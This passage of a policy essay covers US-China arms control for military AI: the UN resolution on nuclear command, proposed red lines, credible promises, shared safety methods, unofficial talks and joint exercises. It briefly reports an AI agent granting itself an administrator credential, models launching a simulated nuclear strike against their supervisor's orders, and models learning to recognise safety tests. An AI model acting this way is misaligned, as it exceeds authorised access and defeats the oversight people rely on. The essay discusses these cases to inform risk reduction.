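Mexico tried to turn these statements into a general rule through a UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also asks them to tell other countries how they carry out these policies, as far as their security allows.

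The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a bulletin from a disarmament group, lists Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States as the eight states that voted against. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

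The resolution cites the 2022 and 2024 pledges with approval, but of the four governments that made them, France, Britain and the United States voted against it and China abstained. They may have objected to its scope more than to its principle. The resolution covers the whole command system, including warning sensors and communications, and asks governments to explain their arrangements to outsiders. A government that described how it uses AI to detect missiles might help an enemy deceive it. The resolution also begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear powers were unlikely to welcome.

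The American delegation also voted against a separate resolution on military AI the same day, and gave a broader reason. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the delegation objected to "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. Klare considers the vote on nuclear command consistent with this outlook.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes the resolution as a key platform for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls it a cautious step that will be limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The second view fits the vote better, because most of the states in favour have no nuclear weapons and so were not giving anything up.

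The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, and on 3 November the Mexican foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said Mexico was still leading the initiative, according to Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*. On 4 December the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

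### Sisson and Jiang's red lines

In September 2026 two participants in the unofficial US-China talks, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposed more precise promises in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both address cyber operations as well as nuclear launch.

According to the Reuters report on the proposals, Sisson argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare.

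As reported, both red lines are meant to prevent an attack on a nuclear command network without a human order. They would not stop a person from ordering one, so both sides would give up less and could accept them more easily. But the word "start" needs a careful definition, because an agent sent to disable air defences could find its own way into a network that also carries nuclear orders. The agent would then have chosen the most dangerous target in an operation that a person started. To cover this case, the promise would have to require that a person approve each network the agent enters, or at least that the agent stop when it reaches one outside its orders.

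Jiang also wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) observes that Chinese experts have begun to define the phrase, while their American counterparts do not use it. The Pentagon's directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even the unofficial talks have produced parallel American and Chinese lists of definitions, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains.

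A government could describe a military AI system as being under human control in very different situations. A system that detects an intruder in a military network and recommends a counterattack might wait for an officer's approval, attack after thirty seconds unless the officer objects, or attack while the officer who switched it on that morning is asleep. A useful definition of human control would therefore specify what the person can see, how long they have to respond, and what the system does if they don't. The system should not attack if nobody responds. This rule is the easiest part of the definition to write down and may prevent the most accidents.

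Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* supports the general idea, describing clear and mutually recognised red lines on security as critical. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of official talks cannot reasonably deliver agreement on red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. That may be true of a full list, but a single rule about nuclear command networks would be a much smaller request, and each government could announce it separately, as Bush and Gorbachev did.

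### What makes such a promise credible

The historical cases suggest that a rival should look first at what a state gives up by making a promise. The table applies this to four promises about AI.

| Promise | Military value given up | Whether a rival could see a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not decide to launch nuclear weapons | Low for most nuclear powers | Probably not before a launch |
| Warning officers will always see the raw sensor data | Very low | Only with access to the warning centre |
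| No AI agent will attack nuclear command networks unless a person orders it | Moderate, because approval takes time | Perhaps after an attack, but not whether a person had ordered it |
| No autonomous weapons | High | Sometimes, from wreckage or behaviour in battle |

A ban on automated launch is a good candidate for a promise without verification because most leaders don't want to hand over the decision. However, a 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. This might mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine, but either would appeal to leaders who fear that an enemy will kill them before they can order a strike. States whose leaders have this fear may therefore be the least likely to renounce automated launch.

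The value of an option can also change. Officers who see no use for an AI agent today may want one badly in five years. Perry World House thinks that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for agreements made now to stay relevant for years. States therefore have reason to make a promise now and set a date to review it.

Where the option is more valuable, a promise needs support from steps that a cheater would be reluctant to take. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival will keep a promise at 50 per cent. If an honest rival and a dishonest one would both sign the statement, the signature does not change that estimate. But suppose an honest rival would also take some visible step 60 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one only 10 per cent of the time, because the step would get in the way of cheating. If the government sees the rival take that step, its estimate should rise to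 about 86 per cent.

Good steps of this kind are hard to find for AI, because a government can delete a program in public and reinstall it in private. Changes to the forces around the software are easier to see. A country that keeps its bombers off alert and puts more of its weapons on hard-to-find submarines has less need for software that saves a few minutes, and satellites can see at least the bombers.

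Governments can also let rivals observe their warning systems. At the end of 1999, the United States and Russia worried that the year-2000 computer bug might cause false missile warnings, so Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to monitor warning data. A similar visit today could show Chinese officers that an American warning screen displays radar and satellite data separately. They could not be sure that other American screens did the same, but they could bring the design idea back to China.

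Domestic law can also help by making cheating riskier for the people who would have to carry it out. American intelligence law requires the president to sign a formal "finding" before certain secret operations begin. *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing*, a 2026 opinion article from RealClearWire, proposes requiring a similar "AI Finding" for any AI system integrated into lethal targeting. A rule that broad might produce so many findings that presidents would stop reading them. It would be more practical if limited to AI in nuclear warning and command, where there are fewer systems and each one matters more.

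A law reassures a rival only if someone can expose violations. The Senate uncovered the CIA's hidden toxin about five years after Nixon's order, whereas the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, until a defector described it. An American law on AI should therefore reassure China more than a Chinese law would reassure the United States, since China has no independent legislature or press to investigate its armed forces. China could partly make up for this by publishing the orders that its Central Military Commission gives to officers who use AI. Any secret order contradicting them would then have to pass through people who knew what their government had promised.

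## Sharing safety methods and talking through experts

A government can also help a rival avoid accidents by explaining how it makes its own AI safer. Americans would be safer if Chinese warning software raised fewer false alarms, because a false alarm could lead China to launch missiles at the United States. But sharing American safety methods might also strengthen China's forces or make its commanders bolder.

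### When helping a rival pays

Suppose China runs ten AI agents in military networks, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing an accident that harms the United States. That makes 0.1 expected accidents a year. If the United States shares a testing method that lowers each agent's chance to 0.4 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.04. But China might then trust the agents enough to run thirty of them, which would raise it to 0.12, more than before the United States helped. The method reduces expected accidents only if China runs fewer than 25 agents.

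Hatz describes a similar result from a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues. In that model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Sharing the method could be a mistake even if China kept to ten agents. If each accident cost the United States $1 billion, the method would save it $60 million a year. But if the method also made the agents better at breaking into American power grids, it could easily cost more than that, and the United States should keep it secret. The best methods to share with a rival fix a fault without making the weapon more effective.

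### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, when the United States kept many of its weapons at allied bases in Europe, some lightly guarded. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. The United States had a lot to gain if the Soviet Union copied the idea, because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer would probably have hit the United States or an ally. Sharing it carried little risk, since a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or accurate.

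In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described American safeguards of this kind in a public speech in Michigan, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt its own. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced this. The United States kept the codes and circuit designs secret, since they could have shown an enemy how to disable or bypass the lock.

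Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares how much the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. In Hatz's summary, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work through the details together, and each side may expose secrets. Later American locks on nuclear weapons were built deep into the warhead, so it was hard to explain them without also explaining how the bomb worked. China sought help with such locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused.

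The recipient may be suspicious too. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, including with helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. It did not supply locks, partly for legal reasons, and Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a secret "kill switch". A government offered foreign safety software for its military AI would also fear a kill switch, and would be right to check for one.

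Ding also considers "Permissive Action Links for AI". One version might keep a cyber agent's attack tools encrypted until two officers entered codes, so an agent that picked its own target couldn't use them. A government could describe this design to a rival in a paragraph without revealing the codes or the tools. The lock would work less well on an agent that could write new tools, which is a practical concern because one of OpenAI's agents created an administrator credential for itself in 2026.

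### Securing Soviet weapons after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads and little money to pay the people guarding them. In late 1991 Congress, at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying them. The programme, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, supplied armoured blankets and safer rail cars for moving warheads, paid for fences and alarms, and helped cut up missiles and submarines. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up the warheads on their territory by the end of 1996. Over about two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

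Some members of Congress objected, fairly, that Russia could spend the money it saved on new weapons, but a stolen warhead would have endangered Americans far more than a slightly richer Russian army. Both sides also found ways to protect secrets. At some sites that Americans could not enter, Russian staff used photographs to show that they had installed the equipment. Russia ended most of this work in 2014, as relations collapsed over Ukraine.

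The United States and China cooperated much less on nuclear security. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that both countries were eager to work together after the political opening of the early 1970s. China wanted to learn, and the United States wanted to resume ties broken off in 1949. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped.

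Work on keeping nuclear material from terrorists later resumed, since neither government wanted them to have it. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese experts that ran from 2014 to 2020. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed the official work, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

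### Scientists who talked before their governments agreed

In July 1958 scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether a state could test nuclear weapons in secret. After seven weeks they agreed that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could detect most explosions down to five kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The next day President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to suspend American tests for a year. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, and the pause lasted almost three years.

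The scientific agreement broke down sooner. American underground tests that October showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American physicists then calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Soviet negotiators suspected that the new data was an excuse to reopen a settled question. The experts had also left open how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site, because the answer depended on how much secrecy each government would give up. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

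Experts at a similar conference could discuss how to test whether an AI agent will stop when ordered to. Their findings would probably go out of date even faster, so they should agree early on a date to revise them, before anyone has a political reason to object.

The Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists first met in 1957, worked without official delegations. The best evidence that they influenced a government comes from 1962. That September, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed using sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to monitor earthquakes with fewer foreign inspectors. In a letter that December, Nikita Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil, but the two governments never agreed on the number of inspections.

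Pugwash has a weaker claim to credit for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American participants had argued since the mid-1960s that defences would speed up the arms race, and Soviet officials at first rejected this view but later accepted it. But defences were also expensive and worked badly, so the two governments might have limited them anyway. Soviet scientists could not freely contradict their government, so it was hard for Americans to know whether they were hearing a scientist's own opinion or the government's. For the same reason, a change in a Soviet scientist's position could be a sign that the government's was changing too.

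Scientists made rules for their own work at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The year before, a group led by the biologist Paul Berg had called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The roughly 140 people at the conference agreed that most of the experiments could resume, with stricter containment for the riskier ones. For example, researchers could use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines, which the scientists it funded had to follow.

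Asilomar is a poor model for armed forces. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. A few Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting to use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. Private companies did not have to follow the American guidelines. A meeting of AI researchers could likewise set good rules for universities without affecting a secret military laboratory, unless a defence ministry wrote those rules into its contracts.

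### What to share about AI, and what to keep back

The lesson of the nuclear locks is to share the principle behind a safety method and keep the details secret. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, applies this to AI in the article that Xiao and other participants in US-China talks co-wrote. He suggests exchanging principles for testing military AI and documents describing the testing process, but not code. The table applies the same approach to other safety practices.

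| Subject | What a government could explain | What it should keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How many trials it runs, how it varies the conditions, and when it tests again | The test cases and the scores |
| Incidents | Categories of failure, with public or invented examples | Logs that show where a system was and what it detected |
| Fail-safes | That an agent shuts down if it loses contact with its operator | Any signal that an enemy could imitate to shut it down |
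| Human authority | What an officer should see, and what the system does if nobody responds | Who the officers are, and how quickly they really respond |

Even a general description of a safety method reveals something. If a navy told a rival that it approves a ship-defence model after 3,000 varied trials without a failure, the rival could work out roughly how much risk the navy accepts, but not which conditions cause a failure.

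Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, should stay secret because anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Operational data and specific vulnerabilities should stay secret too, except perhaps for vulnerabilities in public software that both countries use. If an American engineer finds a flaw in such software that could make either side's AI agents ignore a stop order, publishing a fix would protect both countries, but it would also expose anyone who had not yet installed it.

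Shared incident categories would be useful even if the two sides exchanged nothing else. In the same article, Melanie Sisson distinguishes between errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot explain, and signals distorted by natural causes. She also separates deliberate disruption of a system from accidental or unauthorised disruption. Officers who had learned the same categories could use them in a warning without naming the system. The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao would add a log of cases in which a system's decision differed greatly from what its operators expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Each country could keep its log private and tell the other only which kinds of error were becoming more common.

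Helping a rival keep people in authority over its military AI is in a state's own interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that a country might want even adversaries it does not trust to keep control of their AI, because the alternative is more dangerous. Sun warns that in many systems the person's approval is a formality. A state would therefore help a rival more by describing how an officer can actually stop a system than by stating again that an officer is present.

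### The planned exchange on testing models

Washington and Beijing have announced an exchange of this kind, at least for civilian models. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", according to The Daily Signal. By November the plan was broader. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

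Shared tests could protect Americans directly. Later in November, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, the United States would benefit from Chinese companies testing whether their models help hackers and fixing the ones that do. Bessent's remedy was for American laboratories to keep their lead, which would not make Chinese models safer.

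A test can also help a developer build a more dangerous model. Suppose an American laboratory gives a Chinese company 500 hacking problems with an automatic grader. The company could use them to check its safeguards, or to train a model until it solved them all. The laboratory could reduce this risk by describing the kinds of problem and the score that should delay a release, and letting the company write its own problems. It is safer to share full tests of whether a model refuses a criminal's request or stops when told to. Training a model to pass these would mostly make it better behaved, though the model might only learn to recognise the test.

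The exchange would be more useful for military AI if officers took part, because they could help add detail to Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen that people should be involved in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Officers could start by comparing how each side trains people to question a machine's advice.

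### Unofficial talks on AI

In a Track II dialogue, people who are not serving officials meet their counterparts from a rival country, often with their governments' knowledge. They can discuss an idea without committing anyone to it. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Some of its members have held high office, including Kahl, who left the Pentagon only in 2023.

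The strongest evidence that the dialogue affected policy is the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear decisions, because the experts had agreed on the principle first. The dialogue could only have changed China's position on the principle, since the United States had already made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022. In May 2024 an American official was still publicly urging China and Russia to make the promise, and in November Xi made it. But American diplomats had pressed for it too, and neither government has published anything that shows which effort persuaded Beijing. The dialogue's influence is therefore plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for Pugwash and the black boxes, where historians can trace a specific proposal.

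The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, and focus on the most advanced models. They began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines. Two of them were that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai called for emergency planning and ways to verify safety claims.

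No government appears to have credited these meetings with changing its policy. China's 2025 safety framework discusses loss of control, but some of the Chinese participants also advise their government, so the framework might have covered it without the meetings. Leading Chinese and Western scientists at the meetings have at least signed the same description of the danger, which makes it harder for officials on either side to dismiss loss of control as the other side's propaganda.

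Unofficial talks can also mislead. A retired American official may describe a policy that the current administration has dropped, and a Chinese academic may be unable to say what the army thinks. Each side should treat what it hears as a clue to the other government's thinking rather than as an offer.

### Rehearsing an accident together

Sun proposes joint crisis simulations and suggests setting them at land borders and in contested seas. There is a precedent with nuclear weapons. Between 2004 and 2007, Russia, Britain, the United States and France each held an exercise in responding to a nuclear weapon accident, with observers from the other countries. The observers could see how emergency crews sealed off an area and treated casualties, without learning how the weapon worked.

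An AI exercise could use a one-page description of an invented system, written by organisers from a neutral country so that no player has to describe a real one. The page might describe a fictional country's patrol drone that follows ships, fires only with approval, and mistakes a flare for a missile about once in 500 sightings. In the exercise, the drone's radio link fails, and it then reports a missile while a ship from the other country is nearby.

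Each team would receive only the information its own country could have, and would write down what it believed before choosing an action. After the first round, the teams would swap countries and play again. The organisers would then show the teams both sets of beliefs side by side. If the ship's captain had expected an attack while the drone's operators were trying to recall it, the players could look for a message or signal that would have cleared up the misunderstanding. Each delegation could then check its own forces for the same problem.

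Players can still reveal secrets through their behaviour. For example, an officer who always waits ten minutes before calling a superior may be following a real rule. To reduce this risk, organisers could invite retired officers, who would reveal less than serving ones, and require every team to use an invented rule book. Players might also act more calmly than they would in a real crisis, to reassure the other side or deceive it. Such exercises are therefore better at finding confusing messages and missing procedures than at predicting what a government would do.

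Choosing a scenario is harder because, as Sisson notes, there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any AI military crisis is. Sun would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the less mature ones, in case one develops unexpectedly fast. That would put patrol drones before AI in nuclear command, although a nuclear accident would do far more harm. Two countries able to hold several exercises a year should rehearse both scenarios.

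### Whether AI researchers should lead

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argue that diplomats cannot do this work alone. Arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, they say, but its methods were made for objects that inspectors could measure, such as missiles, which they told apart under the 1987 treaty by the neutrons the missiles emitted. No instrument can yet show that a model will not recommend a nuclear strike. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some models launched a nuclear strike in a simulation against their supervisor's orders.

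Their paper recommends that researchers build tools for checking dangerous capabilities, study how rival AI systems could cooperate, and find ways to notice when people are gradually losing control. It also proposes testing whether computing power predicts danger better for military AI than for AI in general. If it does, states could monitor how much computing their armed forces use. Even a reliable count would miss much of the danger, because a drone's targeting model needs little computing power and armed forces also buy models that companies have trained for civilian customers.

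Accidents are a better argument for involving researchers. If an AI system fires on a rival's ship, the rival will ask why it happened and whether it could happen again. A diplomat cannot answer those questions, and the paper notes that even specialists often struggle to explain AI failures simply. Researchers from both countries who had already agreed on how to investigate such a failure would have a better chance of producing an explanation that both governments believed.

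The paper recommends the Pugwash conferences as a model and calls for AI conferences to help build agreement on policy. It acknowledges that inspections may expose a country's weaknesses and that arms control may be futile while states' interests conflict. Where agreements are too risky, it recommends that states develop AI cautiously and keep talking, but this gives a defence minister worried about the risks little to act on.

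AI researchers are also less independent than the example of the 1957 scientists might suggest. Many of those who know the most about frontier models work for companies that compete with Chinese ones and sell to the Pentagon, and these companies decide what their researchers may disclose. University researchers can speak more freely but seldom see how armed forces use the models. Even well-informed, independent researchers would have to leave some decisions to governments. The experts in Geneva worked out how many stations it would take to detect a nuclear test, but only governments could decide how many inspectors to let in.
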